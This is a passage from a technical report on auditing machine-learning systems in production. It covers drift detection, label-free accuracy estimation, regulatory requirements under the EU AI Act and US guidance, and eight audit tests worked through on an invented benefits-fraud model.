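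Besides raising false alarms, drift tests miss serious faults. Suppose a faulty join gives each payment the risk rating of the payment before it. Each rating still occurs as often as before, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and the stability index are both zero, even though the ratings are no longer related to the shops. The cache that was half an hour behind would be nearly as hard to detect.

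*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* reports both false alarms and missed deterioration. One test, which covered 22 features, raised occasional alarms from sampling noise before the model had got worse. As the model got worse, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed no significant change in the three most important features. Solozobov tested a combination of several indicators on about 590,000 card transactions. The indicators detected every artificial change that altered the features, but nothing when he changed only the relation between the features and fraud. No test that uses only inputs could have detected that change, because the inputs stayed the same.

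So the criticism is right about running one statistical test per feature and sending every significant result to an engineer. It is weaker against checks for known faults, such as missing values, old timestamps and unknown codes, which are easy to run and act on. The alarm levels for these checks should also depend on how much harm the fault does. For example, the bank could blank out the shop rating in another 10% of its stored payments and count how many decisions change. If almost none do, it can leave the alarm level high.

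### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A team can also try to estimate accuracy directly from the model's scores. The simplest method uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its decision being correct. If the bank declines a payment with a fraud score of 0.80, the confidence is 0.80. If it approves a payment with a score of 0.02, the confidence is 0.98. The estimated accuracy is the average confidence over all live payments.

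The method assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are right. But many models are overconfident, so their average confidence is higher than their accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* therefore also uses the change in average confidence since validation to predict the change in accuracy.

A fault in the pipeline can completely invalidate the assumption. In the simplified fraud model, a payment that follows six others on the same card within 24 hours has a score of 0.80. Suppose there are 100 such payments and the score is right, so 80 of them are frauds. The cache then falls behind and returns a count of zero for all 100.

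| | Correct count (6) | Stale count (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |
| Estimated accuracy | 80% | 98% |
| Actual accuracy | 80% | 20% |

The estimate rises by 18 percentage points while the accuracy falls by 60. The model still correctly rates cards with no recent payments as low-risk, but these cards do have recent payments, and the scores don't show this.

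More elaborate methods have the same weakness. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) estimates accuracy from a confidence threshold. If a model was right 90% of the time in validation, the method finds the threshold that 90% of validation cases exceed, say 0.70. If only 84% of live cases exceed 0.70, it estimates live accuracy at 84%. The paper shows that no method of this kind can work in general without assumptions about the model or the change in the data.

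Performance estimates based on a model's confidence assume that the model is calibrated, which is often false. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that calibration frequently fails even when only the mix of inputs has changed. Solozobov warns that these estimates typically overstate a model's performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, which is when an accurate estimate matters most.

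Researchers have tried several ways to make the estimates safer. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) counts any input that is far from the training data as an error and applies a confidence method only to the rest. This would probably help with a £24,000 payment in a coffee shop, but not with a count that is wrongly zero, because zero is a normal value. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect failures, and its method is designed to ignore changes that don't make the predictions worse. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

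Performance estimates made without labels are more reasonable when the change is mild and of a known type. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that calibration from validation remained informative when a scanner or hospital changed but the relation between image and diagnosis stayed largely the same. The paper still recommends manual review or new labels if the estimated performance falls below an acceptable level, if different measures of confidence disagree, or if the estimated share of patients with the disease differs greatly from its level in validation. Once delayed labels arrive, a team can check whether its earlier estimates were reliable. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this by grouping labelled cases by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct.

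### Tracing a shift to its cause

After an alarm, engineers have to find out what changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping a map of what each value in the system depends on. Engineers then ask which subsystem the shift came from, which component of that subsystem could have caused it, and, if no component did, whether a change in the outside world could explain it.

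In one example, a company predicts which customers are likely to leave and ranks special offers for them. If the rankings shift and the customer activity data has changed, but the rules and models that produce the rankings have not, engineers check the data pipeline for errors in reading the activity logs or for a failed job that left old values in place. If they find nothing, they check outside explanations, such as a service outage that stopped customers from using the product.

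The map helps distinguish a change in a value's causes from a change in how the value depends on them. This could explain why the bank's average foreign payment rose in July. If the average within each country is the same as before but more customers are in expensive countries, a change in travel explains the rise. If the average within Sweden has jumped by a factor equal to the number of kronor in a pound, somebody has probably stopped converting kronor to pounds. Leest and colleagues suggest automating such comparisons with Shapley values, which were used earlier to divide a loss of performance among its sources.

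This is a proposal, and its evaluation is left to future work. Some searches will end without an answer, because a hidden fault and an unrecorded outside event can look the same. Someone also has to keep the map up to date, which may be difficult in a company where other teams change tables without notice.

Even a rough grouping of features can save time, as GATE's did at Meta. Engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in one pipeline's performance. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one unusual statistic, so a list of anomalies was useless. Many of the features in the group that GATE ranked as most unusual were related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

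### Releasing a change to a small group first

When the bank itself makes the change, it can check for a loss of performance before most customers are exposed to the change. It can start with a shadow run of the new version, then let the new version decide a small, random share of payments. Colyer describes similar practice at Microsoft, where teams test combinations of changes together, judge them on several measures, and have people review the results for more sensitive data.

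In the conference version of the GATE paper, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), the example pipeline sends 95% of requests to the main model and 5% to experimental ones. In such a small group, large faults show up sooner than small ones. If the bank sends 1% of its payments to a new version, that version decides 1,800 payments an hour. With a normal decline rate of 1%, the standard error of the hourly rate is about 0.23 percentage points. A fault that raises the rate to 3% is obvious within an hour. A rise to 1.2% is smaller than the standard error after an hour, but about four standard errors after a full day.

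The comparison has to keep the versions separate. Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025 went unnoticed for weeks partly because the averages combined results from good and bad servers.

Gradual release is one of the best protections against faults in a team's own changes, because the old and new versions serve customers from the same population in the same hour. A holiday or a sudden wave of fraud affects both equally, so it cancels out when they are compared. But upstream faults cancel out too. If the risk supplier sends wrong ratings, both versions get worse and the difference between them may stay at zero. The bank needs a comparison with earlier data or a second source to notice the fault.

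### Labelling a small sample of live cases

The bank can get some labels before disputes arrive by phoning a few hundred cardholders and asking whether they made a payment. What it learns depends on which payments it asks about.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system works as it did in validation, catching 80% of frauds and declining one honest payment in 500. Of a million payments, it then declines about 2,800, of which 800 (29%) are frauds. The bank can estimate this share with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points by phoning the account holders for 300 declined payments, which would otherwise never be labeled. A fault that makes the system decline many more honest payments would show up within a day or so.

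The frauds the model misses are much harder to measure. The other 200 are spread over about 997,000 approved payments, or about one in every 5,000, so 300 phone calls about them would most likely find none. The bank can do better by calling more often about payments with scores just below the decision threshold. It then has to weight each answer to correct for this, so that a payment with a one in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 payments. But this doesn't help with the stale cache, where the missed frauds have the lowest scores. To find those, the bank needs to choose some calls at random or by a different signal, such as the type of shop.

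In medicine, existing documents can sometimes provide a quick substitute for a label. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that monitors AI models for medical images. A language model extracts the diagnosis from the radiologist's written report, and the system compares it with the imaging model's prediction. Clinical staff review the cases where the two disagree and report back what they find.

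According to the review, the substitute labels can also be wrong. Suppose the imaging model is wrong in 10% of cases and the extracted diagnosis in 5%, and the errors are independent. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the two then disagree in 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of cases. If an update to the language model raises its error rate to 8%, the disagreement rises to 16.4%, and the imaging model seems to have got worse although it hasn't changed. The imaging model can also seem better than it is. If radiologists see its prediction before they write their reports and tend to go along with it, the extracted diagnosis will tend to match the prediction even when both are wrong.

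## What laws, supervisors and audit guides ask for

An auditor who finds that a live system performs worse than it did in validation needs a criterion to judge it by. European law will provide one, backed by fines, but not before December 2027. American bank supervisors have guidance that they do not enforce, and public auditors have their own guide. These texts all cover much more than pipelines, and most of what they require of pipelines is general.

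### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and when

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, and the National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

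A credit-scoring model would fall under the 2027 date, and a model that reads mammograms for a screening service would fall under the 2028 date. The bank's payment model would normally fall under neither date, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its credit category. Cars and aircraft have separate safety laws, which lawmakers plan to align with the Act later.

A high-risk system that a provider sold before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same type and model. If a company starts selling a mammography model in June 2028 and a hospital upgrades its X-ray machines in 2029, the upgrade may shift every score, but the model would probably stay exempt because its design is the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

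### Accuracy, faults and feedback loops

Article 15 is the part of the Act closest to this subject. It requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in both throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). This obligation falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

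The word "consistently" in Article 15 is useful to an auditor because it applies whatever caused the change in performance, so a provider can't defend itself by showing that the model file stayed the same. But the Act does not define how much variation is too much. The Scottish screening model recalled roughly three times as many women after the machines' upgrade, which is hard to call consistent. Article 15 does not make clear whether the small loss of performance from live inputs at the Michigan hospital would be a breach.

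The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. An AUC can stay the same while false alarms triple, so an auditor should check whether the declared figures include error rates at the threshold in use.

The Act requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its environment, particularly those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. This clearly covers a supplier that sends wrong values. Taken literally, the phrase has no limit, since a provider could always pay for another backup feed. Backups and fail-safe plans are optional under the Act, but technical and organisational measures of some kind are required. An auditor can therefore ask what those measures are for each upstream system, and a provider that has none would struggle to show compliance.

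The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that keep learning after sale. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The rule would cover a lender's model that retrains itself every night on its own loan decisions. It would not cover a fixed model, even if introducing that model changed the default rate, as in the earlier lending example.

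### Logs, monitoring after sale and suppliers

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act sets a minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification. Other systems could therefore log the time and score of each decision but not the input features, which a team would need to replay the decision.

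Providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is longer than the 120 days that payment companies often wait for fraud outcomes, but much too short for breast screening, where doctors may find a missed cancer years later. An auditor can connect such a late outcome with the original input only if the organisation kept its logs for longer than the minimum.

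Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. Some of the data may come from deployers, who must monitor the system in use and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan. In July 2026, the European Union replaced that requirement with one for guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. Companies with credit models may therefore have as little as three months between the guidance and the start of their duties.

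For a pipeline, the rule on suppliers may matter more. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party whose tools, services, components or processes the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Since July 2026, the Act has listed failure to do this as a breach that can lead to a fine. Free open-source tools are exempt, apart from general-purpose AI models. The list of what third parties supply doesn't mention data, although a feed of risk ratings could reasonably count as a service. The Act doesn't expressly require suppliers to announce changes in advance, but a provider could write that into the agreement.

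European standards are supposed to turn these general duties into technical requirements. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Union gave the late arrival of these standards as one of its main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Until recognised standards exist, a provider and an auditor can reasonably disagree about what "appropriate" means.

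### Bank supervisors replaced their guidance in 2026

For fifteen years, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

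The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An auditor can therefore use the guidance as a description of good practice, or hold the bank to its own policies if those policies adopt it, but can't report a departure from the guidance itself as a breach.

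Under this guidance, banks should assess the risk from models that rely on the same data, the problem of shared causes in the twenty-feed example. They should validate a model before its first use, except in cases such as an urgent business need. They should then monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, clients, markets or the relevance of the data change. The same principles apply to data, parameter values and whole models from outside suppliers. A bank that buys credit scores should therefore monitor them, even if the supplier won't reveal how it calculates them.

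The old guidance was more specific about pipelines. SR 11-7 included a step called process verification, in which a bank checked that internal and external data inputs were still accurate and complete. It also called for strict control of code changes. The new text has no such step. It refers to input quality as a source of risk but leaves each bank to decide how to check it. This makes sense for a small bank with a few simple models, but it removes the passage that an auditor could most easily have applied to a faulty data feed.

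The definition of a model creates another gap. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so a fallback rule that declines every foreign payment when the model is down would not count as a model by itself. Generative and agentic AI are also out of scope. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, the supervisors plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including both kinds. For now, a bank that uses an agent to review suspicious payments has to rely on its general risk controls.

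### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices mainly by reviewing changes that the manufacturer makes. For most AI devices, the manufacturer must submit the device for review again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

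The FDA has been less definite about performance in real use. Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions, such as those that could cause death or serious injury if they recurred, but a gradual loss of accuracy may not look like a malfunction. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices and detect when it changes, which suggests that it had not yet settled on a method.

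### What NIST and the public auditors offer

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues binds nobody. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and describes the problems of monitoring without setting requirements. It divides monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** whether people get good outputs and can understand the system.
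- **Security:** whether the system withstands attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and standards.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects are good for people.

Pipeline faults mostly belong to the first two, and a company that assigns those two to different teams may miss some faults. When the bank's cache fell half an hour behind, the servers answered every request on time and the model computed the right score for the count it received, so both teams could have reported that their part was working. Operations also got relatively little attention in the workshops and the papers.

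The main gap across all six categories is a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring. One participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, adds that organisations have trouble detecting drift and that their logs are scattered across systems. Its open questions include how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing. An auditor can use the six categories to check whether a monitoring plan is missing anything, but not to judge whether the plan is good enough.

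The audit offices of Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom published a white paper on auditing machine-learning models, which includes a catalogue of audit questions. The paper is guidance for auditors, but the UK's National Audit Office says public bodies can also use it to learn in advance what auditors will look for. The office warns that public bodies often buy models from outside companies without understanding how to maintain them, and that the people who develop a model are almost never the people responsible for it in daily use.

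Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* summarises the paper for the Norwegian office. He wants the documentation to record the hardware and software used and to explain how the agency will maintain the model in live use. If consultants built the model, auditors should ask who will maintain it after they leave. These checks are useful for a pipeline too, because a change in a feed is most likely to go unnoticed when nobody is responsible for the model.

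Beckstrom attributes poor performance on live data to a narrower cause. Developers who test a model on its training data get a result that is too high, and the model then does worse on new data. This does happen, but in that case the validation result was wrong from the start. In the cases described so far, a sound validation result stopped applying because something around the model changed. An auditor who checks only how the developers split their data would miss such a change.

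### Whether an upstream change requires a new validation

The Scottish mammography upgrade is a good test of these texts. The table shows how each text applies to an upstream change like this and to the new threshold that corrects for it.

| Text | What leads to a new assessment | Upstream change alone | New threshold to repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters its purpose | Probably not | Possibly, unless the provider planned for it |
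| FDA rules | A change to the device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Probably not | Quite likely, unless an authorised plan covers it |
| US bank guidance | No fixed trigger | The bank decides | The bank decides |
| NIST report | No requirement | No | No |
| Public auditors' white paper | No legal trigger; auditors ask about maintenance | No | No |

Under EU law, whether upgrading a hospital's X-ray machine requires a repeat assessment depends on what counts as the system. Article 15 distinguishes faults within the system from faults in "the environment in which the system operates", and the X-ray machine seems to belong to the environment. A regulator could still treat it as part of the system, especially if the provider had approved the model only for certain machines. Even if the machine is not part of the system, the provider must still meet the requirement of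 consistent performance. The upgrade may therefore put the provider in breach of Article 15 without requiring anyone to repeat the assessment that would reveal the breach.

The provider may not know about the upgrade. Article 25 covers the provider's own suppliers, but the X-ray machine's manufacturer supplies the hospital. The provider therefore has to learn of the upgrade from the hospital, whose staff may have no reason to connect a routine upgrade with the AI model.

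In both the EU and the US, repairing a model is more likely to require a new assessment than the fault itself. This could discourage manufacturers from recalibrating promptly. The recalibration that GEMINI had to skip was in Britain, under different rules, but it shows that governance can prevent a repair.

If full validation were required after every upstream change, and each of the bank's 20 feeds changed once a month, the bank would have to validate its model 240 times a year, or more than four times a week. That is a good argument against the requirement, since most of those changes would be harmless. Under the more flexible bank guidance, the bank considers recalibrating or rebuilding the model when its performance drops meaningfully.

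But that approach works only if the bank can see the drop in time. A lender that waited for defaults would have learned of Equifax's wrong scores long after the fault had ended, when it had already set interest rates for the loans it made in the meantime. The change itself may be the only early warning of a fault that raises no error.

A short check after each upstream change, with a full validation only if the model's decisions change by more than an agreed amount, would avoid both problems. None of these texts requires such a check, but the EU and American rules on planned changes would allow it. A manufacturer could list the machine software it has tested and describe in advance how it will recheck and reset the threshold for a new version. An auditor can ask for that list and compare it with the versions the hospital is running.

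## The tests an auditor should run

The laws and guides in the previous section rarely explain how to check whether a validation result still holds for the live system. Eight tests can check this for most pipelines, and an invented example shows what each can detect.

Suppose a benefits agency helps people on low incomes pay their rent. It receives 5,000 online claims each working day, and a model scores every claim for fraud within seconds. If the score is below 0.70, the system pays. Otherwise it withholds the payment, asks the claimant for documents, and rejects the claim as fraudulent if none arrive within 14 days. According to the agency's validation report, the model catches 70% of fraudulent claims and wrongly withholds payment on 2% of honest ones. If one claim in 50 is fraudulent, the system withholds 168 payments a day, 98 of them from honest people.

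| Test | Evidence needed | Pass criterion | What a pass can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the validation claim | Validation report, data, code and settings | A second person gets the same figures, and live conditions match | That the labels were right |
| 2. Trace the main inputs | Records of where data come from, interviews with owners | Each important input has a known source and an owner who knows about the model | That the values are right |
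| 3. Recompute features | Logged features, dated source records | No unexplained difference in 300 claims | That the source records are true |
| 4. Replay requests | Logged inputs, scores and decisions; the validated version | No mismatch in 3,000 replays | That the inputs were right |
| 5. Copy live faults onto labelled claims | Labelled claims, measured fault rates | The share of fraud caught falls by less than 3 points, and fewer than 0.5% of decisions change | The effect of faults nobody has measured |
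| 6. Inject faults into a shadow run | A copy of the live system and its alarms | An alarm within 30 minutes, the documented fallback, and a stop within another hour | How the system handles other faults |
| 7. Sample past upstream changes | Change records of the upstream systems | The agency knew of each change and retested, or wrote down why not | Changes missing from the records |
| 8. Label live decisions | Claim files, independent investigators | The 95% interval for wrongly withheld payments stays below 3% overall and 5% in each group | Small changes in the share of fraud caught |

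The numbers in the pass criteria are only examples. The auditor and the agency should agree on them before anyone sees the results.

### Restating the claim and tracing the inputs

The agency's report gives two percentages but no model version, threshold or dates. With the code and data, the auditor can restate the results in full. Version 4.1 of the model, with a threshold of 0.70, caught 420 of 600 frauds and withheld payment on 588 of 29,400 honest claims. The claims came from 2024, and the earnings records were those available 30 days after each claim.

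The auditor reruns the validation and gets the same figures, but the reliability claim still fails the first test. The validation used records from the 30 days after each claim, because employers can take weeks to report what they pay. The live model scores each claim within seconds, before those records exist.

The restated claim should also include the version of the test program. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies models that predict how an environment will change, found that revising the test program changed which tests passed even though the model's weights stayed the same. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so anyone can check that every version was tested on the same cases.

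*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. The paper is about the most advanced AI systems, but the proposal suits the agency just as well. For example, the agency's claim would lapse as soon as someone changed the threshold.

To find the inputs that matter most, the auditor blanks out each feature in turn in the stored claims and counts the decisions that change. Suppose 10 of the model's 60 features account for nearly all the changes, and four of those use earnings records from the tax authority. The auditor traces each of the 10 back through the code to its source and asks the source's owner whether they know a model depends on it.

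The developers' own list of dependencies isn't enough for this. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) examined public pipelines in which developers declare the files that each step uses. Of 3,969 steps that run Python code, 54% used at least one local code file the developers had not declared. Leest and colleagues also found gaps in monitoring at the boundaries between systems, so the auditor should look hardest where one team hands data to another. At the agency, for example, the earnings records pass through a nightly copy run by a team that doesn't know the model exists.

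### Recomputing a sample of features

The auditor picks 300 logged claims at random and recomputes each claim's ten main features from the source records. If all the recomputed values match the logged ones, the true share of claims with a mismatch is probably below 1%. The sample size for this calculation is 300 claims, not 3,000 values, because the ten features of one claim often share a source.

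The auditor should do the calculation twice, first using only records that had arrived before the agency scored the claim. Nine features match in every claim, but recorded earnings differ in 21 claims, or 7%, because the nightly copy sometimes fails and the live code then reads records up to three days old. Allowing for chance, the true share is between about 5% and 10%.

The second time, the auditor uses the complete records available today, and earnings differ from the logged value in 45 claims. The agency could correct 21 of these with a reliable copy. The other 24 differ because employers reported late, which no change to the agency's software would fix.

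This test requires source records with their arrival times. If the tax authority overwrites old values, the auditor can't tell a coding fault from a later correction. The agency would then have to start keeping its own dated copies.

### Replaying logged requests

Next, the auditor runs logged inputs through the validated version of the model and compares the scores and decisions with those in the log. This can reveal faults in the serving software, such as a mistyped threshold or a server still running an old model.

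Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic at first sent to the wrong servers. The chance that n random requests include none of the affected ones is

0.992^n

If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a random sample of 373 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The auditor still has to recognise it. Replaying the request makes this easy if the fault changes the score, but an auditor who only reads the decisions may notice nothing odd.

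A clean result also needs a number attached to it. If a share p of all requests would produce a mismatch, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 replays is

(1 − p)^3,000

If the mismatch rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no mismatches in 3,000 replays would be about 5%. An auditor who sees none in 3,000 replays can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of replays gives almost the same limit. At the agency, a rate of 0.1% could still mean five mismatched claims a day.

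Both calculations require a random sample of all requests. A sample from one quiet afternoon could miss a fault that affects one server at busy times. The log may also leave out requests that never reached the model, like the images of 4,992 women in the GEMINI breast-screening study. The auditor should therefore compare the number of logged requests with the number of claims received.

The agency passes, with no mismatches in 3,000 replays. But the replays used the logged earnings values, including the old ones, so they could not have revealed the fault in the nightly copy.

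### Comparing a model with its replacement

A replay can also compare the live model with a planned replacement. The replacement is supposed to make some different decisions, but its average accuracy can hide new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They compared versions of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks that counted, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. No single warning sign, such as low confidence in the new model, worked best for every task and update.

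Suppose the auditor replays the 3,000 claims through version 4.2 of the agency's model, and 90 decisions differ. Each decision has only two options, so exactly one version is right in each of these cases. Any new errors must be among the 90, so investigators don't need to check the other 2,910 claims to find them. Suppose they find version 4.2 right in 50 cases and version 4.1 right in 40. Accuracy rises by a third of a percentage point, but 40 decisions that used to be right are now wrong.

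If an update changes thousands of decisions, investigators need to know which to check first. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) ranks cases by how much the model's output and the similar training examples have changed, and by how close the case is to known new errors. On credit-card default data, the average new error appeared about 14% of the way down this list, compared with about 36% for a list ranked by the new model's uncertainty and 50% for a random one. Some of the updates tested changed only how the software prepared the inputs.

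However, none of the competing methods compared the two versions' decisions. An auditor who simply checks the changed decisions first might do just as well.

### Copying live faults onto labelled claims

The earlier tests found old earnings records but did not measure how much harm they do. The agency has no reliable labels for recent claims, so the auditor reproduces the fault in the 30,000 claims from 2024, whose outcomes are known.

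In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this for missing, outdated and inconsistent data. They first measure the fault in live data, for example the share of failed joins or the age of each stored value. They then give the old labelled cases the same faults at the same rates and run the model on them. Finally, they give more weight to the old cases that resemble the current population, calculating the weights only from inputs that the fault doesn't affect. The agency would use region and rent but not earnings, because outdated earnings records would otherwise look like a change in the claimants.

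Suppose 7% of the agency's live claims have old earnings values and another 4% have no earnings value. The auditor copies both faults onto the labelled claims. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the mix of claimants has not changed.

| | Records used in validation | Same claims with live faults |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 420 of 600 (70%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Honest claims withheld | 588 of 29,400 (2.0%) | 528 of 29,400 (1.8%) |
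| Accuracy | 97.44% | 97.44% |

The faults change 300 decisions but leave accuracy the same. The system now pays 60 frauds it used to stop and withholds payment from 90 honest people it used to pay. It also pays 150 honest people whose payments it used to withhold. The 150 new errors and 150 corrections cancel out in the accuracy figure, so the auditor should also report how many decisions changed and in which direction. The agency fails both parts of the criterion.

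Suppose 80 of the 90 honest people who now lose their payment had just lost a job. They correctly declare no earnings, but the old records still show a wage, so they appear to be hiding income.

Leest and colleagues found in experiments that reproducing both the faults and the change in population gave better estimates than reproducing either alone. Across 12 datasets with missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points when they assumed that accuracy had not changed since validation.

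Leest and colleagues also simulated a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. In one week, a failed join affected a large share of customers, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. A change in how the service recorded payment methods mattered more. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in another week, when many more customers left than in the week before. The researchers had introduced all the data faults themselves, and in the main experiments they supplied the method with the exact set of faults present. An auditor who has overlooked a fault should expect larger errors.

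### Injecting faults into a shadow run

Deliberately breaking a live benefits system could leave people unable to pay their rent. A shadow run avoids most of this risk. The auditor sends live claims to a copy of the system and damages only the copy's inputs, while the real system processes the same claims as usual. The copy needs its own data stores, since a fault in a shared store would reach real claimants. It also needs working alarms that go to the staff who normally receive them.

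Stale, missing, duplicated and late data are a good minimum. Eshun and colleagues list other causes that are easy to imitate, such as an expired security certificate or a scheduled job that gets stuck. The agency's results might look like this:

| Fault in the shadow copy | Alarm | Fallback | Time to stop after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings records three days old | None in four hours | None; the model used the old values | Not stopped |
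| Earnings missing from 20% of claims | After 12 minutes | Average earnings | 95 minutes |
| Every earnings record duplicated | After 9 minutes | None | 40 minutes |
| Population register replies 10 seconds late | After 1 minute | Claim went to a caseworker | No stop needed |

The agency passes only the last part. It has no alarm for old earnings, even though it already has that fault. Missing earnings quickly set off an alarm, but the system then ran for another 95 minutes. At 500 claims an hour, the fault would have reached about 180 live claims.

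Staff took so long because they restored the previous model without the feature code it needed. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) warns that returning to an old model may also require returning to old feature definitions and other dependencies. The auditor should time how long it takes to get the model and its dependencies working together again, not just to restore the model file.

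One successful alarm is weak evidence. Even an alarm that goes off in all ten trials of a fault could still miss about a quarter of such faults, by the same calculation as for the replays. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a tool that makes repeated trials easier for systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. A developer chooses a stage, a type of fault and the number of questions to affect, and the tool reports how often it identified the damaged stage.

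Shadow runs can also find problems that isolated tests miss. In experiments on software upgrades for embodied agents such as robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that isolated tests caught 60% of the detected problems and only shadow runs caught the other 40%. These percentages exclude problems that neither method caught. The isolated tests found no cases of unstable retrying, which depended on live timing.

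A shadow run can't fully test the switch that stops the live system. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026) describes testing on a small share of real traffic as the usual next step. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) reports a similar approach in industry. Engineers first compared a new routing system's choices with those of the existing one, then switched the new system on for one narrow operation and region. They had documented a kill switch, traffic limits and a way to roll back.

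The agency could likewise test its switch on 1% of claims during a quiet hour, with caseworkers ready to handle them. The test carries some risk, but so does relying on a switch that nobody has used.

### Past changes and old evidence

The auditor also checks how the agency handled real changes. Suppose its upstream systems recorded 120 changes over the past year. The auditor samples 30 at random and finds that the agency knew about 18 of them and retested the model after nine. Allowing for sampling error, the agency probably knew about between 45% and 75% of all the recorded changes. To look for unrecorded changes, the auditor can check the feature logs for sudden jumps on dates when no upstream owner reported a change.

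The agency may have had good reasons not to rerun every test. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set out when an old result still counts. In their system, each result is a signed record, and it remains valid for a new version only if all of these conditions hold:

- An authorised person or program signed the record.
- The rules for that test are the same.
- The intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
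- Every declared input to the test is the same as before.
- The record is not too old.
- The result was a pass.

They show that reusing such records leads to the same release decision as rerunning every test if four conditions hold. The declared inputs must include everything that could change the result. Each input must have a recorded version or an agreed way to compare it. The test must give the same result for the same inputs, or follow the same statistical rule each time. The program that approves releases must enforce the six conditions above.

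The program they built did enforce them. It blocked eight of nine kinds of misuse or error, such as using an edited result or a result from a different deployment. It missed a change to the definition of the group in a fairness test, because nobody had declared that the test depended on that definition.

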